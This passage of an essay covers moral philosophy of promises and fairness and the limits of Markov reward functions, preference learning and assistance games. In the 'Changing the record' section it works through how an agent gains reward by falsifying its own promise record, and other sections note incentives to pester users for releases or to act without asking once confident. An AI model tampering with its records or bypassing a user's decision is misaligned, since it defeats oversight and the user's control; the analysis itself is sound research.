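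One could also restrict the account to the basic bearers of value. We can easily be pleased that egrets are happy, so perhaps only the egrets' happiness has to merit a response, and not the whole lonely world. Bykvist replies that we often evaluate whole situations, lives and outcomes, and that these surely merit our favour too. The restriction would be especially awkward for a consequentializer, who ranks whole histories. It would suit Anderson much better, since she already traces the value of states to the people and creatures in them.

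A promise can't be a solitary good because it needs someone to make it and someone to receive it, and the unfairness to Dina likewise needs patients with claims. Even if the egret example showed that fit cannot explain all value, Ben could still merit a response from Ann. He could also merit one despite the objection from partiality, once the account allows for relations. The wrong-kind-of-reason objection is more serious, because Ann too can have useful reasons to respect Ben that have nothing to do with what he merits.

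### What is it that is good?

Defenders of good-state accounts disagree about what a state of affairs is. Tucker (2024), in *States of affairs and our connection with the good*, criticizes a popular view that states are abstract objects resembling propositions. On this view, states exist necessarily, even when they don't obtain, that is, when things aren't as they describe. For example, the state of everyone being happy exists even though many people are miserable.

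Ross had already seen the difficulty that if a state's intrinsic value depends only on its internal features, and obtaining isn't one of them, then "everyone is happy" is good even though it is false. Ralph Wedgwood defends abstract states by arguing that we need to compare things that never happen, such as Chris's living to 85 and his dying at 55. Tucker replies that we can compare the value each *would* have if it happened. This reply matters for choosing between outcomes because most of the outcomes an agent compares will never occur.

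Tucker adds two arguments of his own. First, abstract states represent lives and friendships, and it would be strange if the representations were good in themselves while the lives and friendships could not be. (A good painting can be worth more than its subject, but only because the painter adds something.) Second, abstract states seem to derive their value from whatever makes them obtain. "Everyone is happy" would be worth more with billions of happy people than with one, although the abstract state is the same.

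He concludes that only concrete facts have intrinsic value. He takes a fact to consist of particular things having certain properties or standing in certain relations, at a particular place and date. This suits promises better than another concrete account, which assigns value to events distinguished only by when and where they happen. On that account, Ann's carrying the boxes and her keeping her promise would be one event, because they happen together, and could have only one value. Facts can differ even when they coincide, and a ranking that gives value to both promise-keeping and help needs some such distinction.

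On the other hand, Tucker recognizes no negative facts, but Ann might break her promise by not turning up. Someone who accepts his view would have to attribute the badness of this to a positive fact, perhaps that she sat at home after giving Ben her word.

These are disputes among people who accept good-state accounts, and Tucker's repair doesn't make persons valuable in the way Anderson wanted. Tucker argues that if Linus is good because he is kind, then it is also good that Linus is kind, and counting both would count the same good twice. So he attributes intrinsic value to the fact and not to Linus. He accepts that Linus matters, but calls this *dignity*, which does not come in amounts and which nobody has a general duty to promote. This is a reasonable way to avoid adding up the value of persons, but it also means that even an accurate inventory of intrinsic value would omit Ben's importance.

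### From neutral value to Ann's own reason

On a good-state account, Ben's relief is simply good, so anyone who can promote it has a reason to do so. But Ann's promise seems to give a reason only to Ann. Defenders of the *value-first* view, that all reasons come from value, have to explain how a neutral value can give a reason to only one person.

Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, traces part of the puzzle to Nagel, who distinguished reasons that everyone has from reasons that only some people have. A reason not to murder can be neutral, because everyone has it, and still support a constraint, because each person acts on it by not murdering. Neutrality and constraints conflict only when one adds Nagel's assumption that every reason is a reason to promote something. The constraint on one person, say Franz, then has to be explained by saying that he has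 a reason other people lack, which is to promote his own not murdering. Nagel then began to speak of relative *values* as well, which Schroeder thinks he never separately explained.

Jörg Löschke treats all value as neutral and explains relative reasons as second-order responses to it. Suppose Ben's importance is a neutral value, and Ann responds to it appropriately by keeping her promise to him. Her response is then neutrally good too, and in keeping the promise she also responds appropriately to the value of that response. Strangers can recognize that value and perhaps encourage her, but they can't be faithful to Ben in her place, so the reason is Ann's even though the value is neutral.

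The difficulty is that Carl's and Dina's faithfulness to their friends has the same kind of value as Ann's. If Ann should promote appropriate responses, she should give up the taxi so that there are two such responses instead of one. The value-first theorist has to say that the appropriate way to respond to the value of one's own fidelity is to be faithful, even if this means fewer appropriate responses in total. That is plausible, but "appropriate" then plays the same role as "fitting" in the other account. Ben might also prefer Ann to respond to him, and not to the value of responding to him. Löschke's defender can answer that the value explains Ann's reason even if she does not think about it, a distinction that consequentializers also make.

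### Good, or orange?

Consequentializers let goodness vary from person to person. Schroeder objects that "good relative to Ann" has no clear meaning. Dreier replied that it is only a theoretical term, but Schroeder points out that any other word would then do as well. We could say that each person ought to bring about whatever is most *orange* relative to her. Nobody finds this principle attractive, but if the term gets its whole meaning from the theory, it is the same principle as saying that each person ought to bring about whatever is best relative to her.

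An ordinary consequentialist can ask people to consider whether pain is bad before they accept any theory of right action. Nobody can judge in the same way whether Ann's breach is worse relative to Ann than two breaches by strangers. The relative version isn't simpler than its rivals, either. Ross needs one entry for promise-breaking in his list of duties, whereas a consequentializer needs a separate assumption about Ann's breaches, Carl's, and everyone else's. Schroeder allows that there may be a good explanation of why these assumptions are so alike, but followers of Ross can also try to explain what the duties on their list have in common.

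Many people find it compelling that one may always do what leads to the best outcome, and consequentializers claim to preserve this idea. Schroeder replies that they preserve only the sentence that expresses it. An atheist who named his wristwatch "God" could likewise accept the sentence "God exists" without believing in God. The consequentializer's best hope is to say that "best" changes its reference with the context, as "I" does. But if Ann then says "Everyone may do what is best", she means that everyone may do what is best relative to *Ann*. By her ranking, Carl should break his own promise so that hers is kept, which the consequentialized theory denies.

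Portmore, Hurka and Michael Smith take a more promising answer from fitting-attitude accounts. An outcome is better relative to Ann if it is fitting for Ann to prefer it, and better without qualification if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it. This gives "good relative to Ann" a meaning that we can grasp without the moral theory and that is clearly related to ordinary goodness. Schroeder calls the idea important but argues that the two definitions conflict. Applied to the taxi, his argument is as follows.

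1. Both sides agree that one broken promise is better, without qualification, than two. That is why constraints seemed puzzling in the first place.
2. By the definition of "better", it is fitting for everyone to prefer that only one promise be broken.
3. Ann is one of these people, so it is fitting for her to prefer the outcome in which she alone breaks her promise.
4. By the definition of "better relative to Ann", that outcome is better relative to her.
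5. So she ought to give up the taxi, and the constraint has disappeared.

### The spectator and the friend

In *Consequentialism, Constraints and the Good-Relative-to*, Suikkanen (2009) rejects the second step. He suggests that an outcome is better without qualification if it would be fitting for an *impartial spectator* to prefer it. The spectator is an imaginary person who has no ties to anyone and takes no part in what happens. If two outcomes differ only in that two otherwise identical people have swapped positions, it is equally fitting for her to value either.

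In Suikkanen's example, Joe can kill Jill to stop her killing two people. The spectator fittingly prefers that Joe kill her, because more people will then have a chance of a worthwhile life. Joe should care about those lives too, but he can also fittingly care about his own involvement, so he may fittingly prefer the outcome in which he doesn't kill. Similarly, the spectator would prefer one broken promise to two, while Ann can fittingly prefer to keep her word to Ben.

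The same device answers the objection from partiality. The father may fittingly prefer that his own child survive, which makes that outcome better relative to him. The spectator would prefer that the two other children survive, which makes that outcome better without qualification. The two judgments are consistent.

A referee objected that Joe, who doesn't share the spectator's preferences, seems not to care which outcomes are better. Suikkanen replies that people should care about this a lot, but within limits. When an agent has no special involvement or relationship at stake, her ranking matches the spectator's, and caring about the better outcome leads her to the right act. When she does have one at stake, she should sometimes care more about something else.

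This reply gives the consequentializer a meaning for "better relative to Ann". It improves on simply assigning her breach a weight of 10, because one can ask whether a preference is fitting without first asking what she ought to do. But Suikkanen says, without deriving it, that Joe's having to kill makes it unfitting for him to prefer the outcome in which fewer people die, and someone who rejects constraints can deny that. Emet, who doubts that such preferences are fitting, thinks that constraints have no place in any theory that bases all reasons on value, relative or not.

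### Rankings made from fitting preferences

Fitting-attitude accounts therefore don't rule out rankings of outcomes. Suppose that, for any two histories, it is fitting for Ann either to prefer one or to be indifferent between them, and that these attitudes never form a cycle. They then give her a ranking. Carl has a different ranking, and the spectator has a third. A consequentializer can tell each person to bring about the highest-ranked history available. Anderson would object to this instruction, but the definition of value doesn't rule it out.

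The definition doesn't require it either. Schroeder gives a reason for doubt in a footnote, which is that preferences have constraints too. Suppose that Ann could cause Carl and Dina to prefer the better of two outcomes by preferring the worse one herself. Her preference would still be unfitting, even though it would prevent two other unfitting preferences. Otherwise, the demon could make it fitting to prefer a saucer of mud. Nobody thinks that we need a special kind of relative value to explain this. Each person's preference has to fit its object, whatever other people prefer. Schroeder asks why constraints on action should be any more puzzling.

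Neither account of value establishes that we should judge acts by how they change the world, the view of reasons that Hurley challenged. A consequentializer might appeal to this view because acts, unlike preferences, change the world. If the view is true, a fitting-attitude theorist can direct Ann to the taxi based on what she should prefer. If it is false, Ben can merit her keeping her word as the firefighter merits admiration, and Ann can know that she should go to him without ranking histories.

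## What can a reward function express?

Suppose philosophers had settled which histories Ann should prefer, and an engineer wanted a machine to act on the same ranking. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a reward function gives the machine a number after each step and the machine learns to maximize the expected total. Most reward functions depend on only one step at a time, but whether someone keeps a promise depends on both what she said on Monday and what she does on Saturday.

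### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the machine's surroundings as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of:

- a set of states, including a starting state;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for any current state and action;
- a reward function, which assigns a number to each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

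"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and the action, however the agent got there. A Markov reward likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on.

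The designer decides what a state contains. Unlike a full world-state, a state in a model may contain only a robot's position on a grid. Keeping states small helps an agent learn, because it learns what to do in a state by visiting it repeatedly. If every history counted as a different state, the agent would hardly ever see the same one twice. With two possible actions at each step, there are over a million sequences of twenty actions.

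### Saying left and going right

Suppose an agent announces "left" or "right" and then turns left or right. The state in between does not record the announcement. We want the agent to keep its word, whichever direction it announced. LR denotes the history in which it announces left and turns right, and LL, RL and RR are defined in the same way. Announcing left or right earns a reward of a_L or a_R, and turning left or right earns d_L or d_R.

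1. The histories in which the agent keeps its word earn LL = a_L + d_L and RR = a_R + d_R.
2. The mismatches earn LR = a_L + d_R and RL = a_R + d_L.
3. The same four rewards appear in both pairs, so LL + RR = LR + RL.
4. If keeping its word earns the agent V either way, then LR + RL = 2V.
5. Two numbers that add up to 2V cannot both be less than V. At least one mismatch therefore earns as much as keeping one's word, or more.

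For example, if announcing left earns 3, announcing right 1, turning left 2 and turning right 4, then LL and RR earn 5 each and RL earns 3, but LR earns 7. Discounting doesn't help, because it multiplies both turning rewards by the same factor. Letting LL and RR earn different amounts doesn't help either. If both earned more than both mismatches, their sum would be larger than the mismatches' sum, which step 3 rules out.

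A designer could still make LL the single best history by rewarding "left" at both steps. That would train the agent to go left rather than to keep its word. If someone else chose "right" as the announcement, the agent would still go left.

Adding one bit of memory to the state removes the problem. If the state after the announcement records which word the agent gave, a turn can earn 1 if it matches the record and 0 if it doesn't. LL and RR then earn 1, and LR and RL earn 0. The reward is still Markov, because the record is part of the current state. The agent needs the record too, because it wouldn't know which way to turn if it had forgotten its announcement.

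### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

The announcement case is an instance of a general result. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney et al., 2021) considers three ways to specify a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, and ranking histories of a fixed length. For each, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express. In one example, an agent with two states and two actions should choose a different action in each state, and either assignment is acceptable. If we swap the action names in one state, the task becomes choosing the same action in both states, as in the announcement case. In another example, the agent should keep moving in one direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, but the state records only its position.

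A reward function can also fail to capture Pettit's idea that a faithful friend would have come even if circumstances had been different. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward function can favour one over the other, because the agent does the same things and earns the same rewards under both. Similarly, a reward for what Ann does on Saturday cannot distinguish a faithful Ann from one who would have stayed at home if a better invitation had come. Training in more varied circumstances would reveal some of these differences, but only for the circumstances that arise.

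To find out how common such failures are, they generated random lists of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists could not be expressed by any Markov reward function, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random lists are not much like promises, but the result suggests that the failures also occur outside specially constructed examples.

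Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It requires a complete description of the environment, which engineers seldom have. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. So a reward function that teaches promise-keeping in one household might fail in another.

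In 2023, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate identified further practical objectives that standard Markov rewards cannot specify. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives, several of which can take account of the past. A *reward machine* has a finite number of internal states, which change as events occur and determine the current reward. The record of "left" or "right" is a very small example. *Linear temporal logic* instead uses formulas about whole histories, such as "whenever the agent makes a promise, it eventually keeps it", and the agent maximizes the probability that the formula is true. But a single broken promise makes this formula false, so after a first breach the agent has no reason to avoid a second.

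Reward machines and temporal logic can each express objectives that the other cannot. The closest match to Ann's ranking is a function that assigns a number to every possible history, but Subramani and colleagues say such functions are generally intractable to optimize. None of the 17 methods was both the most expressive and easy to optimize with current techniques.

### How a promise reverses a preference

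Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what preferences over histories must be like for this to be true. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, there is a utility function u over histories, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises u. These increases add up to the utility of the whole history. A reward function can therefore represent any preferences that satisfy the four conditions, as long as the reward can depend on the whole history so far.

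A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the same event t could come before either of two continuations, A and B. The condition is that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may vary with the event. An earlier event can thus weaken or erase a preference between later ones, but it can never reverse it.

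Much of what promises do is reverse preferences. Before Ann promises to carry Ben's boxes, she may reasonably prefer a quiet Saturday, but afterward she should prefer carrying them. In the announcement case, turning left should rank above turning right after the announcement "left" and below it after "right". Whichever turn ranks higher without an announcement, one of the two announcements has to reverse the order.

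Bowling and colleagues trace Abel's two-state example to a violation of this condition, and report that enlarging the state resolves it. If the state records what was announced, "turning left after announcing left" and "turning left after announcing right" are different events, so no preference has to reverse. The mother with one treat to give made the same kind of change when she counted the fair toss as part of the outcome.

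### Two vaccine schedules

Fairness can also depend on the past. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two schedules for delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries, A and B. Under the first, A receives 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and B receives 20,000 in each of the next two. Under the second, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first schedule people in B wait two months for any vaccine, and some may fall ill in the meantime.

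Two functions are enough to express the difference. A *status function* takes the history so far and returns a number for each party, such as how many doses that party has received. An *aggregation function* combines these numbers into a single score. Suppose the score is the negative of the gap between the two parties' totals. The schedules then compare as follows, in thousands of doses.

| End of month | Totals, A first | Score | Totals, equal shipments | Score |
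|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 20, B 0 | −20 | A 10, B 10 | 0 |
| 2 | A 40, B 0 | −40 | A 20, B 20 | 0 |
| 3 | A 40, B 20 | −20 | A 30, B 30 | 0 |
| 4 | A 40, B 40 | 0 | A 40, B 40 | 0 |

Alamdari and colleagues call the score at the end *long-term fairness*, and the two schedules are equal by that measure. *Periodic fairness* combines the scores at regular intervals. The monthly scores add up to −80 for the first schedule and 0 for the second.

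Adding up the scores hides which country was behind. Suppose the first schedule runs again with B going first. The total falls to −160, although the countries have now taken turns. To give credit for taking turns, we can add up each country's lead or shortfall across the rounds before combining the countries. A's lead over the average is 40 in the first round and −40 in the second, so it cancels out. We can't determine mathematically which measure is right. Going first next time makes up for a child's wait for a swing, but it doesn't make up for the death of someone in B in the second month.

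A reward based only on this month's shipment cannot compute either measure. The designer must again add memory, by including the running totals in the state with a fixed rule for updating them. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has a finite number of possible values and a machine with a fixed number of internal states can work out the current value by reading the history step by step. A total that can grow forever fails this test, though the designer can still store it in practice if the process ends soon enough. Their learning method also requires the overall score to be a sum of the scores at separate times, so it doesn't cover every measure of fairness.

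Memory slows learning, because the agent has to learn what to do for each combination of totals. Their algorithm speeds this up by calculating, for each real experience, what would have happened if the totals had been different. They tested it in a simulated shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers, who are not always at the counter. Agents trained this way shared 100 doughnuts more fairly than agents that had the same memory but learned only from what actually happened.

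### How long to remember

Running totals become a burden when the process is long. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a memory that fades:

new memory = γₚ × old memory + latest benefit

If γₚ is 0.9 and nobody receives more than 1 unit per step, the memory never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, however long the process lasts. A benefit loses half its weight after about 6.6 steps, or after about 69 steps if γₚ is 0.99.

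In one experiment, agents were trained to distribute two resources per step among ten recipients, two of whom could always make especially good use of the resources. Agents with complete running totals learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but in runs of 10,000 steps they did no better than agents with no memory. Agents with fading memories could still keep inequality low in the longer runs. The experiment used one learning algorithm and a fixed amount of training, so another method might cope better with growing totals.

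Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral argument for forgetting. Suppose one person uses a resource alone for ten steps before a second person arrives. If all past use counts in full, the newcomer may receive nearly everything until he catches up, even though the first person took nothing from him. Gradually forgetting past use makes this correction smaller.

A memory that fades is wrong for promises, however. If Ann promises in January to help Ben in June, his claim is as strong in June as it was in January. The memory should hold the promise at full strength until Ann keeps it or Ben releases her. That requires only a list of open promises, which is finite if there is a limit on how many can be open at once. But each promise that may be open or closed doubles the number of possible lists, so ten promises give 1,024, and the agent has to learn how to act in all of them.

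### Paying for promises

Even if the state records every promise accurately, the designer has to decide what to reward, and the obvious choices give the agent bad incentives about which promises to make.

If a digital assistant earns 1 for every promise it keeps, it can increase its total by promising to do things it would have done anyway. Ten kept promises to answer the next message would earn ten times as much as one kept promise to help Ben move. If it instead loses 10 for every promise it breaks, it can get the best possible score of 0 by never promising anything. Even a promise with a 1% chance of failure lowers its expected score by 0.1, so Ben may not get a commitment he would have been glad to have.

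Combining the two doesn't solve the problem. Let the assistant earn k for keeping a promise and lose p for breaking one. If it will keep a given promise with probability q, making that promise changes its expected reward by

qk − (1 − q)p

Suppose a reward function adds k when an assistant keeps a promise and subtracts p when it breaks one. If the assistant keeps a promise with probability q, making the promise changes its expected reward by qk − (1 − q)p. With k = 1 and p = 9, this is zero when q is 0.9. When q is higher, the assistant gains reward by making promises, even ones that are of no use to anyone. When q is lower, it has a reason not to make a promise, even if the other person understands the risk and wants the promise anyway. The expression is zero for every q only if k and p are both zero, and then there is no penalty for breaking a promise. Subtracting reward when the assistant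 makes a promise and restoring it when the promise is kept has the same effect as penalizing breaches, apart from any discounting.

Releasing the assistant from a promise causes a similar difficulty. If Ben's permission cancels the penalty, the assistant can gain by pestering him until he gives it. If his permission doesn't cancel the penalty, the assistant has a reason to turn up after he has told it to stay away. Ann would accept a release that Ben offered freely, but she wouldn't pester him for one.

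These effects largely disappear if someone else decides which promises the assistant makes, as when a user assigns it a task. If the assistant decides for itself, the designer can reward the benefits of making promises, such as Ben being able to plan, and keep the penalty for breaking them. The assistant will then promise when the benefit exceeds the expected penalty, which is close to how a sensible person decides. But the designer has to measure what each promise is worth to the person who receives it.

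### Changing the record

In a formal model, a fixed rule updates the record of what the agent announced, and the agent cannot interfere with it. In practice, the record may be a file that the agent can edit. Suppose the agent has announced "left" and then discovers that turning right would add 3 to its reward. A turn that doesn't match the record subtracts 10, and the effort of changing the record subtracts 1.

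- If it turns left, it earns 0.
- If it turns right, it earns 3 − 10 = −7.
- If it changes the record to "right" and then turns right, it earns 3 − 1 = 2.

The agent gets the most reward by falsifying the record. Abel and colleagues briefly mention this general kind of tampering as a known problem with using rewards to teach. The designer can penalize changes to the record, but the reward function then needs evidence of those changes, which the agent may also be able to alter. Keeping a copy of the record where the agent cannot reach it is a sensible precaution.

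A ranking of histories doesn't have this weakness, because a history in which the agent said "left" contains that announcement whatever the file shows. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguishes preferences over *future states*, which concern how the world will be once the agent has finished a course of action, and especially long afterwards, from preferences that can also concern what happens along the way. Someone who cares about the world in both the year 3000 and the year 4000 still has only preferences over future states. An agent that wants the file to match its turn at the end of the day can satisfy that preference by changing the file, but this doesn't help if it wants to do what it said it would do.

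The distinction between preferences about states and preferences about courses of action is independent of the one between agent-neutral and agent-relative aims. Wanting to be rich in ten years is agent-relative and concerns a future state. Wanting everyone to break fewer promises is agent-neutral, but it concerns what people do and not only the resulting state. Ann's preference for keeping her promise to Ben is agent-relative and concerns her own course of action. A Markov reward can express some preferences about courses of action because it can score an action while the agent is performing it. It depends on records only to score what happened earlier.

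Preferences may seem too easy to ascribe if they can concern anything in a history, as Maurice's defence of his travel plans showed. Byrnes points out that people easily recognize activities that extend over time, such as going to a football game, although nobody can define them mathematically. He expects future AI systems to recognize such activities too, and suggests that designers might make some of them motivating in themselves. Keeping a promise could be one. He presents this as a direction for research. Without a mathematical definition, it is hard to check whether a system's idea of keeping a promise would still match ours when the system could gain by breaking one.

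### Weights, priorities and bans

A system that keeps its promises will also have other work to do, so the designer must decide how much a breach matters compared with that other work. The simplest method, which fits easily into a single reward, is to subtract a fixed weight, such as 10, for each breach.

A single number cannot generally represent lexical priority, which puts avoiding breaches before everything else. Lexical priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's *continuity* condition, under which any outcome can be offset if its probability is small enough. Bowling and colleagues note that dropping this condition leads to utilities with several dimensions. In a small environment, a single reward with a very large weight on breaches can give the same results as lexical priority. Suppose any two policies either have equal expected numbers of breaches or differ by at least one in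 a million, and their other rewards never differ by more than 100. A penalty above 100 million per breach will then always put avoiding breaches first. But the designer must know both figures, and the penalty may be too small in an environment where expected numbers of breaches differ by less.

The designer could also set a limit by using a *constrained* Markov decision process, in which the agent maximizes one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some minimum. Bowling and colleagues give an example with pairs of rewards that we can interpret in terms of promises. Suppose the first number in each pair measures useful work and the second is +1 for a kept promise or −1 for a broken one. The second number must average at least 0.

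1. Option A is an even chance of (1, −1) or (0, 1), which averages (0.5, 0). The limit allows it.
2. Option B is (1, −1) for certain. The limit forbids it, so the agent prefers A.
3. Now mix each option equally with (0, 1), a kept promise and no work. A becomes (0.25, 0.5) and B becomes (0.5, 0).
4. The limit now allows both, and B produces more work, so the agent prefers B.

Mixing the same prospect into both options has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. The reversal also makes poor moral sense, since the agent may now risk breaking one promise because it has a chance of keeping another. If the promises were to different people, the person it let down would have no reason to accept that.

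Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, develops a version of lexical priority that tolerates the small risks that earlier caused trouble for absolute bans. Each outcome has a *deontic weight*, which measures how far the agent upholds its duties, and a separate value. The agent calculates the expected deontic weight of each act, rounds it to the nearest multiple of some number, and chooses the act with the best rounded figure, using expected value to break ties. Suppose Ann rounds the expected number of breaches to the nearest 0.05. The train, with a 1% risk of failure, rounds to 0, and the bicycle, with a 40% risk, stays at 0.4, so she takes the train. Sleeping outside Ben's building would improve her chances by one in a million. That almost never changes the rounded figure, so she can stay at home unless her risk is right at the edge between two figures.

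The rounding creates a problem of its own, which Barrington illustrates with an example. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill and no duty to save lives.

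If he knew that the first chamber was loaded, he should not pull the trigger, because of his duty. If he knew that it was not, he should not pull it either, because he would frighten Amber for nothing. But he doesn't know, and a 1% risk of killing counts as zero, so he should pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake. This violates the *sure-thing principle*, which is closely related to independence, so no utility function over outcomes can represent his verdicts. Barrington accepts this and argues that it is reasonable for someone who believes in absolute duties.

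An agent could also divide a forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, which would again require the agent to remember what it has done.

To train such an agent, Barrington proposes rewarding it for doing what it ought to do rather than for getting good results. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary reward function would reward the agent when the drug worked and penalize it heavily when the patient died. Barrington's would penalize the agent for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovered. A second design has one module that proposes acts and another that vetoes those with unacceptable risks. A Markov reward can penalize the prescription if the state and the action show how risky it is. But such a reward, like the weight of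 10 on Ann's breach, records a judgment about what the agent should have done and no longer measures how good the outcome was.

Barrington's main reason for absolute constraints is safety. If an AI system concluded that killing millions of people would be for the best, it would be far more likely that something had gone wrong with the system than that it was right. This is a strong argument for banning acts that are almost never justified, but a much weaker one for banning all promise-breaking, since people often have good reason to break promises.

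### The promise that lost

If a reward function gives promise-keeping a finite weight, the agent can miss a dinner it promised to a friend in order to save a drowning child, but the weight doesn't preserve the friend's claim. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish the *overall* assessment, that saving the child is right, from *contributory* reasons, such as the outweighed promise.

In reinforcement learning, the best policy gives the overall assessment, and the reward is the most natural place to look for the reasons behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik find two difficulties with treating rewards as reasons. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the reward for taking it in a given state is one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, whereas numbers can always be added together. A separate reward function for morality would keep moral considerations apart from the agent's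 other goals, but it would still allow only one respect in which an action could be morally good or bad.

Suppose an agent breaks a promise to attend a dinner in order to save a child. It receives 100 for saving the child and −10 for missing the dinner, for a total of 90. It might also receive 90 for saving someone in slightly less danger when it had made no promise. The two rewards are the same, but the agent owes someone an apology only in the first case. The designer who chose 100 and −10 knew about the promise, but nobody could infer the promise from the total.

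The designer could keep the rewards separate, as a list with one number for each consideration. According to Bowling and colleagues, Shuwa Miura has shown that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express more than those with one. But to choose, the agent still needs a rule for weighing the numbers against each other. The state could also record that the agent owes an apology, with a small reward for making one. This reward would have to be smaller than the penalty for missing the dinner, or the agent could gain by missing dinners and apologizing. With the right numbers, the agent would save the child and then apologize to its friend. The promise would remain in the record as the reason the apology is due, but in the total that the agent maximizes, the apology would count as one more way to earn points.

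## What is lost when preferences are learned and pooled?

In the drowning child example, the designer chose the rewards of 100 and −10. Few people could write down such numbers for everything they care about, so engineers usually estimate each person's preferences from what that person does or says. If a system serves many people, engineers must also combine these estimates. Promises cause problems both in estimating preferences and in combining them.

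### From choices to numbers

*Inverse reinforcement learning* reverses ordinary reinforcement learning: it starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. People make mistakes, so the method needs an assumption about how often they choose the better option. Under the most common one, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss under the name *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability that someone chooses option c is proportional to

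exp(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility for her and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1 and going to Ben is worth 2 units more to Ann than staying at home, she goes with a probability of about 88%. From many such Saturdays, a learning system can work backwards to the 2 units.

Chatbot developers mostly use comparisons. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score u, on the assumption that

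P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

If 73% of people prefer answer a to answer b, a's score should be about 1 higher than b's. Engineers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

### What Ann's choice leaves open

Ann may have taken the taxi because she owed it to Ben, because she wanted to break as few promises as possible, or because she wanted to seem reliable. Reward functions based on each of these motives, with the same loss of 10 for staying at home, make her choice equally probable, so observing it doesn't favour any of them. Further observations would help. If Ann also keeps promises that nobody else knows about, concern for her reputation becomes a poor explanation. If she keeps today's promise even though this means breaking two next week, she is not minimizing the number she breaks. But two people might make the same choices in every possible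 situation for different reasons, and we could not distinguish their motives however many choices we observed.

A Markov reward cannot express a promise unless the state records it, so an engineer might let the system consider any utility function over whole histories. This makes a person's preferences harder to infer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she prefers apples, but a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits just as well. A similar function would fit Ann's Saturday perfectly and predict nothing about the next one. Engineers can favour simpler explanations, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that simplicity alone does not rule out the theory that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

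Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling how people arrive at their preferences. In their model, a person evaluates her options in several ways, weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. Ann might consider what she owes Ben and how tired she is, and conclude that the promise matters more. Her choice shows only that conclusion, but her words may show more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that language models could supply approximate meanings for words like "helpful" and "honest", because they learn from text how people use such words. If Ann says "I promised him", she gives evidence of her reason that a record of taxi rides lacks. That evidence isn't conclusive, because someone concerned only with her reputation would say the same thing.

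### An assistant that asks

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines these preferences as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future includes who does what, so the proposal covers histories as well as end states, and Ann can prefer futures in which she keeps her promise.

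Russell models the relationship as an *assistance game*, in which a human knows what she wants and a robot has to help her get it without knowing what it is. The robot assigns probabilities to what she might want and revises them as she acts. She can respond to the robot by making requests, refusing permission or deliberately teaching it, whereas someone whom a system only observes cannot.

An invented example shows why uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose Ann's robot assistant can send the taxi away. It thinks there is a 60% chance that Ben has already released her. If he has, sending the taxi away gives her a free Saturday, which is worth 3 to her. If he hasn't, she loses 10. Keeping the taxi is worth 0, and interrupting her with a question reduces the value to her by 0.1.

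- Sending the taxi away without asking is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2.
- Asking first, and sending it away only if she agrees, is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.7.

So the assistant asks Ann. But if it is 99.5% sure that Ben has released her, sending the taxi away at once is worth about 2.94 and asking is worth about 2.89, so it sends the taxi away without asking. In this calculation, Ann's answer matters only as information about what she wants, so an assistant that is confident enough acts without letting her decide.

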